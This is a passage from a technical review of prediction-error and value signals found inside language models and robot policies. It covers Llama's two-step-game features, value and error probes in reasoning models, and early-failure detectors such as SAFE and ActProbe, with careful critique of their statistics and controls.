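Llama played worse and less like Q-learning when Demircan and colleagues switched off the TD feature. Switching off a control feature, the one in block 34 with the lowest correlation, didn't worsen the fit to Q-learning, but they don't report how it affected Llama's scores. In another test, they multiplied the TD feature by −10, and features in later blocks then correlated less with both action values and TD errors. This suggests that later blocks use the TD feature to compute value.

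### A grid and a graph

The second task tested whether Llama could follow another agent's learning. Fifty Q-learning agents each learned to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid, and Llama read their moves and rewards and predicted each next move. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it wasn't just copying sequences of moves. Demircan and colleagues then switched off four features, one in each of four blocks, that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while switching off weakly correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect.

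In this small grid, copying moves from the best earlier episode predicted the agents' moves almost as well as Q-learning did. In a 7 × 7 grid with random starting positions, copying predicted moves at about chance level, but Llama still learned to predict them. Llama's features also correlated more strongly with Q-learning's values than with those of the copying rule. This is good evidence that Llama was not simply copying, although a learner that builds a map of the grid could also have passed the test.

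The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words generated by a random walk through 15 connected points, each with its own word and four neighbours. It had to predict the next word, and the best possible accuracy was 25%.

TD learning can work without rewards by predicting future visits. A *successor representation* is a table M in which M(s, u) is the discounted number of times a walk from word s is expected to visit word u. Each step produces one error for every word u:

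$$\delta_u=\mathbf{1}[s_t=u]+\gamma M(s_{t+1},u)-M(s_t,u)$$

The first term is 1 if u is the current word and 0 otherwise. It takes the place of the reward.

Llama's features correlated with these errors at up to 0.60 and with a measure of surprise at only 0.18. The surprise measure came from a model that counts how often each word follows another. Switching off the best-matching feature, in block 64, reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

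So ordinary surprise does not explain the match well, but word recognition might. Early in the sequence M is nearly zero, so the formula gives an error close to 1 for a word when it is present and 0 otherwise. A feature that only recognises the word would therefore correlate with the error. Demircan and colleagues also do not report a control feature for this task, so the fall in accuracy may not be specific to the TD feature.

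### Error, reward or surprise

The correlation of 0.58 in the two-step game is the highest among roughly 2,000 active features. It probably isn't due to chance, although picking the best of so many features can produce a high correlation from noise. The autoencoders learned from 18,000 recorded moments, equivalent to 300 runs. Even if each run counted as a single observation, the best of 2,000 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.2.

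A more serious risk is that the search found a feature that tracks something related to the TD error rather than the error itself. Large errors come early in a run and after the rules change, so a feature for "the game is still new" or "the rules have changed" could correlate with the error fairly well. A correlation of 0.58 means the feature and the error share about a third of their variance, so such alternatives remain plausible.

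Demircan and colleagues also partly fitted the reference error to the data. They averaged the TD error over the last four transitions because this fit both Llama's behaviour and its activations well. Averaging makes sense for a transformer, which can process many past transitions at once, but choosing the number of transitions by fit makes the correlation look stronger. Choosing it on some runs and measuring the correlation on others would avoid this.

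Reward and surprise are the most obvious alternative explanations for a signal that looks like a TD error. To distinguish them from a TD error, an experimenter could hold the final reward constant and change what the model has learned to predict.

| Points expected | Points received | Reward | TD error | Size of the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | +5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

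The bottom row is the hardest for a single sparse-autoencoder feature to match, because ReLU keeps its activation from falling below zero. The feature could signal a bad surprise only by dropping below its usual level, as dopamine neurons do, or else the model would need a second feature. Demircan and colleagues show that their feature and the TD error jump at similar moments after the rules change, but they don't report a comparison like the one in the table.

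The control for the intervention could be stronger too. A feature with almost no correlation to the TD error may hardly be active during the game, in which case switching it off would do little whatever its role. A better control would be a feature that tracks the points received and is as active as the one that tracks the TD error. If switching it off reduced performance just as much, playing well might depend on knowing the reward rather than on a prediction error.

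Switching a feature off also can't show which way it pushes learning. The 2018 experiment with the recurrent network offers a better design. An experimenter could raise Llama's TD feature after one choice and lower it after another, then see whether Llama later prefers the first. A feature that encodes only the size of the surprise shouldn't produce that preference, but one that encodes reward could, so the experimenter would also need the comparison in the table.

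Demircan and colleagues called for replications in other language models in the first version of the Llama study, published in October 2024. For the 2025 conference version, they repeated most of the analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The correlations were similar to Llama's in all three tasks, but they don't report switching off features in either model. Both models played the two-step game worse than Llama even though their features matched the TD error about as well, so a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model can use the signal to play well.

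The first step of the game matters most for early warning of failure, because it never earns points, so any TD error there reflects a change in expectations. In the plotted runs, Llama's feature jumps when a choice leads to an unexpected fruit, before any points arrive. But by then Llama's context contained the results of many earlier episodes, which an agent on its first attempt at a task would not have. Xu and colleagues looked for prediction errors in this harder first-attempt setting, in language models solving mathematics problems.

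## Value and prediction-error neurons in language models that reason

A language model that works through a mathematics problem gets no reward along the way. Its answer is right or wrong at the end, and it may never have seen the problem before. Xu and colleagues treat the question plus whatever the model has written so far as the state. The value of that state is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there.

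### Sampling the value of a partial solution

Xu and colleagues estimate this probability, which can't be calculated directly, by cutting the solution at each paragraph boundary, letting the model finish it K times with fresh random sampling, and taking the share of correct answers. A finished solution needs no sampling because its value is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A paragraph's TD error is then the change in value from its start to its end, since the discount factor of 0.99999 makes no practical difference.

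Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a train that travels 180 km in three hours and then 100 km in two. The correct answer is 280/5 = 56 km/h. With K = 10, one failed solution might look like this.

| Text so far | Correct completions | Value | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | |
| Adds the distances to get 280 km | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Averages 60 and 50 km/h to get 55 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
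| Gives 55 as the final answer | | 0 | −0.2 |

The value after the mistake is above zero because the model caught the mistake in two of the ten completions. Adding a paragraph to the text has a deterministic result, unlike a robot's grasp, so each true prediction error is also the advantage of writing that paragraph.

The estimated errors include sampling noise. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a paragraph, two estimates from ten completions each will still differ by 0.4 or more about 12% of the time. An inaccurate value estimate also distorts the errors for the paragraphs on either side of it. If the 0.8 in the table is too high, the first paragraph looks better than it was and the second looks worse.

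### A value probe on the question

Sampling is far too slow for a running monitor, so Xu and colleagues trained probes to read value from the residual stream. Their value probe is a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It doesn't learn from sampled values. It learns from complete responses, token by token, by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\right)^2+\left(r-V(s_T)\right)^2$$

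where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The formula doesn't show whether training holds γV(s_t) fixed as a target. If it doesn't, this is the Bellman residual minimisation that Fujimoto and colleagues tested, which can learn the wrong values. Suppose the first step of a solution is equally likely to be good or bad, and decides the outcome. The true value after that step is 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. With γ = 1, the sum above is smallest when the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25, because spreading a change over several steps lowers the sum of squares. In a long response whose outcome is settled early, the estimate would climb or fall evenly with position until the end. AUROC at a single position wouldn't reveal this error, because 0.75 still ranks above 0.25.

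Xu and colleagues chose TD learning because a probe trained to predict the final reward directly may rely on fixed properties of the question. But their main test reads the probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, when only properties of the question are available. Two attempts at the same question have identical activations at that point, so an AUROC computed within one question would be exactly 0.5. At this position the probe can predict which questions the model tends to fail, which is a legitimate value estimate, but it can't identify which attempts at a question will fail.

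The probe was also read at the last token of the finished response. On Minerva Math, another set of problems, its AUROC stayed mostly above 0.8 for four models. The response already contains the answer at that point, so some of the signal may come from recognising a bad answer rather than forecasting one. The paper leaves for future work whether changes in the value estimate can anticipate mistakes in the middle of a solution.

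### Pruning to one per cent

The paper's main claim is that a small set of neurons carries the value information. "Neuron" here means one number in the residual stream. Most of the interventions use Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning. It has 3,584 neurons per layer, so 1% is about 36.

Xu and colleagues added up the absolute weights connecting each input to the probe's hidden layer, then removed the inputs with the smallest totals. The AUROC hardly changed even after they removed 99% of the inputs. This held for several layers, for Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and for mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

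The pruned probe needs very few inputs, but the other inputs may carry the same information. The residual stream is highly redundant, so a new probe trained on the other 99% of the inputs, or on a random 1%, might do as well. Comparing these probes matters because the signal at the start of a response is modest. Question length alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.62 in the paper's comparison.

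In that comparison, the value neurons reached an AUROC of 0.67, though question length did better on one of the models, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The 0.05 margin is also inflated, because the reported result uses the best-performing layer and the best of 15 pruning ratios. A fair test would choose the layer and ratio on one set of questions and measure the AUROC on another. With 100 test questions, of which the model fails 25, an AUROC near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over several models reduces this error, but choosing the best of many settings biases every model's score upward.

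A transfer test gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues trained the value probe on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then applied it to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.692 on GSM8K, slightly above the 0.661 for question length. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probability of its first token had 0.570.

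### What a question alone gives away

One of the baselines in that test was a simpler kind of probe, which had an AUROC of 0.641. It comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, who asked whether a model's activations predict a correct answer before the model writes its first token. They averaged the activations for the questions a model got right, μ₊, and for those it got wrong, μ₋, and scored each new question by where it falls along the line between the two averages:

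$$w=\mu_+-\mu_-,\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_++\mu_-)$$

Nothing is fitted beyond the two averages. About 160 questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540.

They found the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two baselines were the model's stated confidence and a classifier trained to predict, from only an embedding of the question, whether the language model would answer correctly. The embedding is a list of numbers from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

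| Questions | Direction | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

On the other five models, the embedding classifier was slightly better than the direction on TriviaQA but lost its advantage on new subjects. Across all six models and the three new sets of factual questions, the direction beat both baselines in 17 of 18 cases. This is decent evidence that the direction captures more than a question's topic or wording, because a classifier given only the wording transferred worse.

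The direction may still measure something other than the model's estimate of its own chances. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and fame predicts success for almost any language model. One could test this by using one model's activations to predict another model's mistakes. If that worked as well as predicting the model's own mistakes, the direction would measure how hard a question is in general rather than the model's knowledge of itself, though it would still be useful for an alarm.

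Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had even lower scores than those it answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted these replies as errors when computing the averages, which would explain low scores but not scores below those of ordinary errors. The researchers suggest that the direction also captures confidence.

The direction failed on GSM8K, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may depend on different internal signals. Directions found on one dataset were mostly at right angles to those found on another. A direction found on GSM8K predicted success there reasonably well, which agrees with the 0.641 that Xu and colleagues got on GSM8K when they found the direction on mathematics problems instead of trivia.

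Another difference is that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't prompt the models to reason. Their models answered only 10.7% to 44.3% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for the Qwen model that Xu and colleagues used. Predicting whether a model can answer a word problem with little or no working is a different task from predicting whether it will reach the right answer after a page of working, so the near-chance result doesn't show that prediction would also fail for long reasoning.

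### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of the Qwen 7B model to zero and tested the model on MATH500, where its normal accuracy is 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed a random 1% of neurons and, separately, 1% that a probe with the same design had picked out for predicting the next token. Two further controls used standard measures of importance, one based on the size of the weights and the other on Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network can be removed.

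| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The network clearly needs these neurons for something, but the effect is so large that I doubt they encode only value. The corridor agent showed that a policy can act well without a value estimate. If the model had lost only its estimate of how well a solution was going, we might expect it to backtrack less or stick with bad approaches, but an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a model that can no longer do mathematics at all.

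One ordinary explanation is that the probe picked neurons with unusually large activations. In most language models, a few residual-stream neurons have activations far above the rest, and zeroing those can wreck the computation whatever they represent. The probe might well select them, because the training signal for each input weight grows with the activation it multiplies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap with large activations may be a confound and that a probe trained on different responses might select different neurons. They claim causal evidence in the abstract but call the results preliminary in the section on interventions.

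Xu and colleagues address part of this worry in an appendix, where they zeroed layer 2 neurons identified using four published accounts of outliers in language models. Removing *massive activations* left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. Removing *rogue dimensions*, a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between representations, caused the largest drop of the four, to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. So the known outliers don't account for the damage in layer 2. However, the appendix doesn't report how many neurons each control removed, and it omits layer 5, where the damage was greatest. Setting each value neuron to its average instead of zero would be a cleaner test, since it would remove the information while keeping the activation at its usual size.

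The next-token control supports the paper's case. Its neurons overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, so the selection procedure doesn't pick the same outliers whatever the target. But removing the neurons that best predicted the next token did no harm, even though predicting it is the model's whole task. A high probe weight is evidently a poor guide to what the network uses, which makes it harder to say why removing the value neurons did so much damage.

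The value neurons are fairly stable across related models. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in the original Qwen 7B model with the top 1% in SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Neurons in both sets made up 28% of all the neurons in either, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. About 44% of the top neurons in SimpleRL-Zoo were therefore already in the top 1% before reinforcement learning.

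### Reasoning and recall

To see whether the value neurons matter specifically for reasoning, Xu and colleagues removed those in layer 2 and tested the model on five sets of questions.

| Questions | Type | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
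| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

They take the contrast as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward. The contrast does rule out that the edit in layer 2 simply destroyed the model. However, editing layer 2 did the least damage, and the same test in layer 5 could have come out differently.

Answer length may also explain the contrast. Suppose the edit gives every token a 0.2% chance of an error that ruins the answer. A five-token answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time, and a 300-token solution 55% of the time. A test could separate reasoning from length by having the edited model copy a long passage, which takes many tokens but little reasoning.

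It isn't obvious that factual recall should be independent of a value signal, because a trivia question also has a value, the probability that the model answers it correctly. If the neurons represent expected reward in general, the model should use them in both mathematical reasoning and factual recall, or in neither. The results fit better with neurons that are used for mathematical working itself, or with a separate value signal for it. The failure of the trivia direction on GSM8K also suggests this.

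In the paper's limitations, Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but they don't give its results.

### Neurons that follow the error

Xu and colleagues used the sampled step values to find the second kind of neuron. They trained another small probe to predict the TD error of each paragraph from the activations in that paragraph, and pruned it in the same way. They call the surviving inputs *dopamine neurons*, by analogy with the monkey experiments, but say the name implies no biological correspondence.

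The paper's main example is neuron 1517 in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one MATH500 solution that starts with a low chance of success, the neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a key step, around the 300th token, and again when it works out the answer. In another solution, which starts well but fails, the activation dips between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model makes its mistake. The researchers found the same neuron when they repeated the search on Minerva Math, and two more plotted examples look similar.

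These are selected examples, and a neuron that responds to any confidently stated result would produce the same peaks. Results that are confident but wrong would distinguish such a neuron from a real error neuron, whose activation should fall because the TD error there is strongly negative.

The numerical evidence is weaker than the plots. For the Qwen 7B model on MATH500, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the sampled errors averaged 0.281 over all layers, so it must be higher in some of them. But the researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs whose value changed by more than 0.3.

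Removing small changes leaves only large rises and large falls, so a probe can do well by telling the two apart. If rises and falls are equally common, a probe that always gets the direction right but gives no information about size has a correlation of 0.87. If it gets the direction right 66% of the time, the correlation is about 0.28. Xu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3, the best of the four they tried. Lowering it to 0.1, which includes more of the ordinary paragraphs, reduced the average correlation to 0.152. Raising it to 0.4 reduced the average to 0.193, perhaps because few examples remained.

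Using the probe as an alarm would be harder. In a solution of twenty paragraphs, perhaps one contains the fatal mistake, and most of the others barely change the odds of success. The probe was never trained on paragraphs that barely change the odds, and a test that leaves them out can't measure how many false alarms they would cause.

Xu and colleagues rescale each neuron's activation by subtracting its average over the whole response and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops the probe from scoring well just by recognising hard questions, but it creates another problem, because the average and standard deviation depend on text the model hasn't written yet. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 in the first of four equally long paragraphs. If it is 0 in the other three, the first value is rescaled to +1.7, and if it is 4 in the other three, the first value is rescaled to −1.7. Early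 values could therefore contain information about the outcome. A live monitor would have to rescale using only the text so far.

To test whether the two kinds of neuron are connected, Xu and colleagues removed the top 20% of value neurons from earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. This changed the shape of neuron 1517's curve, while removing a random 20% left it mostly intact. They interpreted this as a sign of a connected reward system. But in the smaller model, removing 1% from a single layer ruined its performance in mathematics. Removing 20% might therefore change the behaviour of almost any later neuron, so the test needs a comparison with later neurons unrelated to reward.

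### Choosing steps with the error probe

Xu and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a practical test. They used the error probe to guide a search in which the model proposes alternative next steps and a score determines which one to keep. The search reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% when choosing steps at random and 67.3% when using the model's own estimate of correctness.

The log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference model scored 63.5%, worse than random choice. This ratio is guaranteed to equal a TD error only for an ideal policy, so the poor result is a reason not to rely on the formula for real models, but it doesn't refute the formula in general. On GSM8K, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-ratio scored 92.8%, compared with 90.7% for random choice. The error probe, trained only on MATH500, again did best, at 94.4%.

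These gains suggest that the error probe also captures something useful about ordinary steps, despite its filtered training data, although a few steps with large changes could account for most of the benefit. The gains can't show that the probe reads out an error rather than a value. All the candidates at a given point continue the same text, so they share the same earlier value V(s). Subtracting V(s) from each candidate's value doesn't change their order, so ranking by TD error gives the same choice as ranking by the value of the new text. A test that distinguishes the two would have to compare the probe's scores for steps from different solutions, such as a step that raises a poor solution's value from 0.1 to 0.5 and one that lowers a good solution's value from 0.9 to 0.6. An error probe should score the first step higher, and a value probe the second.

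## Detecting failure early in robots and control agents

A score used to choose between candidate steps only has to rank them. An alarm on a running robot also needs a threshold, and it has to go off while someone can still act. An alarm can get the same AUROC by predicting a failure, by detecting one that anyone watching could already see, or merely by responding to how long the run has lasted.

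### Alarms from a critic

The simplest alarm for an agent with a critic goes off when the critic's value falls to some level c. If the critic is exact and its value is the probability of success, runs that set off an alarm at c = 0.2 succeed at most one time in five. The alarm also goes off in every failed run, because the value reaches zero by the end. But even an exact critic doesn't guarantee any lead time. If a robot's camera can't show whether its grip on a cup is firm or loose, the value stays high until the cup slips.

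A level alarm goes off immediately on a hard task whose chance of success was only 15% to begin with. An engineer who wants to know when a run gets worse can instead measure how far the value has fallen from its highest point so far:

$$D_t=\max_{k\le t}V(s_k)-V(s_t)=\max_{k\le t}\left(-\sum_{j=k}^{t-1}\delta_j\right)$$

The second form holds when γ = 1 and no reward has arrived. In that case, a falling value and a run of negative TD errors trigger the same alarm. When the robot drops the cup and the value falls from 0.8 to 0.1, D is 0.7. An alarm on single errors would miss a slow decline from 0.6 to 0 in sixty equal steps, but D still reaches 0.3 after thirty steps.

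This alarm misses runs that were hopeless from the start. It also becomes more sensitive as a run goes on, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. A long but uneventful run can therefore trigger it.

### Critics that predict damage

Value can be low when a robot harmlessly misses a cup, and high when it reaches the cup by knocking over a glass. A *safety critic* predicts whether the agent will violate a constraint, such as hitting a person. Let the cost c be 1 at a violation, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. The critic estimates the discounted risk of an action:

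$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k c_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

TD learning can train the critic, with the cost in place of the reward. Because the critic takes the action as an input, the agent can reject a dangerous action before carrying it out.

The discount factor largely determines how early the warning comes. With γ = 0.8, a violation that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.33, and one six steps ahead has a risk of 0.26. An alarm set at 0.3 therefore goes off five steps before the violation. If the violation has only a 50% chance of happening, the alarm goes off two steps before it. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but it also spreads the critic's errors further, as in the two rooms that Penedones and colleagues studied.

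In 2020 Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues paired such a critic with a recovery policy in a method called Recovery RL. They first trained the critic on recorded data that included violations. Then, as the agent learned its task, the recovery policy took over whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeded a threshold. In simulated tasks and on a physical robot, Recovery RL balanced successes and violations better than the earlier methods they compared it with.

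### When the critic meets something new

Both kinds of alarm can fail to go off in unfamiliar states. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in *CoinRun*, their critic still gave its highest outputs at the end of the level, so a value alarm would have missed the agent running past the coin. False alarms are also possible if a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, lowers the value.

Violations are also rare in most data, so a safety critic may output a risk near zero where its training data contains none. Searching for a safer action can worsen this underestimation because it favors actions whose estimated risk is too low, just as choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.4, and each estimate is independently 0.2 too high or too low with equal probability. The lowest estimate is 0.2 unless all ten are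 too high, which happens once in 1,024 cases. With a threshold of 0.3, the agent nearly always finds an action that looks safe.

Unfamiliarity can be a warning of failure, but a new task is unfamiliar even when it is going well. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested two novelty detectors, RND and LogpZO, on VLA models, after adapting both to learn from failed runs as well as successful ones. On tasks the detectors had not seen, their AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.53 for OpenVLA, about chance level, and 0.82 and 0.83 for π0-FAST, an earlier relative of π0.5. When π0-FAST failed, it often moved the arm into strange positions and out of the camera's view, whereas OpenVLA tended to freeze.

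### How SAFE scores a run

SAFE is a failure detector for policies without a critic. Gu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, with 50 runs of each. They held out three tasks at random and used runs of the other seven for training, tuning and setting the threshold. Each run had a single label, success or failure, with no record of when a failed run went wrong.

At every decision, SAFE takes the activations of the policy's last layer and combines them into one list, e_t. A small network turns these lists into a failure score. In the SAFE-LSTM version, a recurrent network reads the lists in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its training target at every step is the final label of the run. The SAFE-MLP version gives each moment its own score and adds them up:

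$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

SAFE-LSTM is close to a critic trained separately from the policy, because it learns to predict the final outcome at every step, which is Monte Carlo learning. With ordinary training, its ideal output would be one minus the value. But Gu and colleagues weighted failures and successes to count equally, so the output isn't the deployed policy's probability of failure.

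The failure score from SAFE-MLP can't fall, so if a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, whatever the drop added stays in the score. If g gave the same output at every step, the score would only measure elapsed time.

On LIBERO, the number of steps perfectly separates successful runs from failed ones, because the simulator ends a run as soon as it succeeds and lets failed runs continue to the step limit. To account for this, Gu and colleagues cut every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task before calculating the AUROC. Their runs on real robots and in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, had the same length within each task whether they succeeded or failed.

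### Setting the threshold

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from the scores of past successful runs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use its simplest form. Suppose nine successful runs had highest scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.70, and the engineer accepts false alarms in at most α = 20% of successful runs. The threshold is the score at rank

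$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 10\times 0.8\rceil=8$$

which is 0.50. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.50 only if it takes one of the top two, and the chance of that is 20%.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes with time, because scores naturally rise and fall during a successful run. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, set out the formula for this type of threshold:

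$$\zeta_t=\mu_t+h\,\sigma_t$$

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at step t, and σ_t measures their spread. For each run in a separate group of successful runs, the engineer finds the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t over all steps, where s_t is the run's score at step t. The engineer then sets h so that a share 1 − α of these largest values fall below it. Suppose h = 1.5. If the average is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05 at step 10, the threshold μ_t + hσ_t is 0.175. If the average is 0.30 and the spread is 0.20 at step 50, the threshold is 0.60. A score of 0.4 would therefore set off an alarm at step 10 but not at step 50.

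The guarantee covers false alarms in successful runs, but not missed failures or the share of alarms that are false. If 90 of 100 runs succeed, α is 15%, and the detector catches 8 of the 10 failures, it could also raise 13 or 14 false alarms.

The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, which isn't true for a new task. When Gu and colleagues applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

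### Results on unseen tasks

The table gives AUROCs on tasks held out from the detectors' training. The nearest-neighbour method compares activations with those stored from successful and failed runs. STAC-Single measures how much the policy changes its plan between decisions, and action variance measures how much ten sampled actions differ. Token probability measures how unlikely the policy's action tokens were. The SimplerEnv policy is a reproduction of π0.

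| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| STAC-Single | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Action variance | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| Token probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.49 |

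SAFE has the best average in simulation, but only by a small margin. Its AUROCs had a standard deviation of 4 to 12 points when Gu and colleagues varied which tasks they held out, so the ranking within a column is uncertain.

The results in the real-robot column are the best controlled. Each of the 13 tasks contributed 30 successful and 30 failed runs of equal length, so a detector could not use the task or the run length to predict failure. SAFE-MLP reached 0.87 on familiar tasks there but only 0.64 on new ones, even though it had data from each full run. Gu and colleagues suggest that the failures in these tasks were too varied to have a common signature.

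### How early SAFE's alarms come

Gu and colleagues had people watch videos of failed runs and mark when each one failed. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before the marked time. On LIBERO with π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after just one time step. The robot has barely moved by then, so the alarm must depend mostly on the task and the layout of the scene. Such an alarm can be a legitimate forecast, like a probe's prediction from a mathematics question alone, but it doesn't come from monitoring the run.

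The failure times marked by people also make other alarms look earlier than they were. Annotators marked a frozen robot only after it had been stuck for a few seconds, and a robot that kept missing its grasp only after several attempts. If a run looked fine until time ran out, they marked the failure at the very end. An alarm that goes off as soon as a robot freezes would therefore count as early. In the two failed real-robot runs that Gu and colleagues show, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

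### Watching only the actions

Huang and colleagues argue that internal features mix the policy's behaviour with the scene's appearance, so a detector trained on them learns details of its training tasks. Their detector, ActProbe, uses the policy's actions instead.

Many VLA models plan H actions at a time, carry out the first K, and then plan again. Consecutive plans therefore overlap. ActProbe measures how much they disagree, using the *temporal consistency error*:

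$$\text{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-K)\,m}\sum_{i=0}^{H-K-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-K}-a_{t+i\mid t}\right\rVert^2$$

Here a_{t+i|t} is the action planned at step t for step t + i, and m is the number of values in an action. Suppose the old plan moves the gripper forward 2 cm in each of the next two steps, and the new plan moves it forward 2 cm and then back 1 cm. The differences are 0 and 3, so the error is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. ActProbe uses the overall size of the planned actions as its other signal, because large corrections often precede failure.

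How well signals like these work depends on how a policy fails. An older method, STAC, samples many plans and compares them. In the SAFE experiments on new LIBERO tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.85 for π0-FAST, whose actions became unstable when it failed, but only 0.48 for π0. If a robot smoothly carries an empty gripper to a drawer, its actions may show no sign of failure.

Huang and colleagues compared detectors by their highest score in the first quarter of each run. Averaged over the tested policies, ActProbe and SAFE-MLP had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.76 on familiar tasks, and 0.74 and 0.65 on new ones. The wider gap on new tasks fits the argument about scene appearance, but ActProbe also has far fewer inputs, which by itself makes overfitting less likely. In the three settings where STAC-Single applies, it also scored higher than SAFE-MLP on new tasks (0.68 versus 0.64).

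The same comparison included versions of SAFE trained on TD targets instead of final labels. Across all nine tests, the TD versions averaged 0.69 with the recurrent network and 0.68 with the other, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for the originals. TD training gave no general advantage for early warning.

ActProbe's inputs include elapsed time and a numerical code for the task description, as well as the actions. In a test with the GR00T policy on household tasks, its AUROC on coffee-making tasks was 0.82 with the right description, 0.63 with none and 0.40 with one from another category. It could therefore be estimating task difficulty from the description.

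Even in the first quarter of a run, elapsed time could help both ActProbe and SAFE-MLP detect failure. If a quarter means a quarter of each run's own length, it contains more steps for a failed LIBERO run than for a successful one. Measuring every run after the same number of steps would remove this advantage.

ActProbe's real-robot results are weak. Huang and colleagues trained the detectors in simulation and tested them on replayed recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe judged 6 of 12 pear runs and 5 of 12 carton runs correctly. SAFE-MLP got 2 and 3 right, and STAC-Single got 0 and 1. Since every run either fails or succeeds, either always raising an alarm or never raising one must be right on at least 6 of the 12 runs in each task. ActProbe did no better than that on either task.

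### Finding where a run goes wrong

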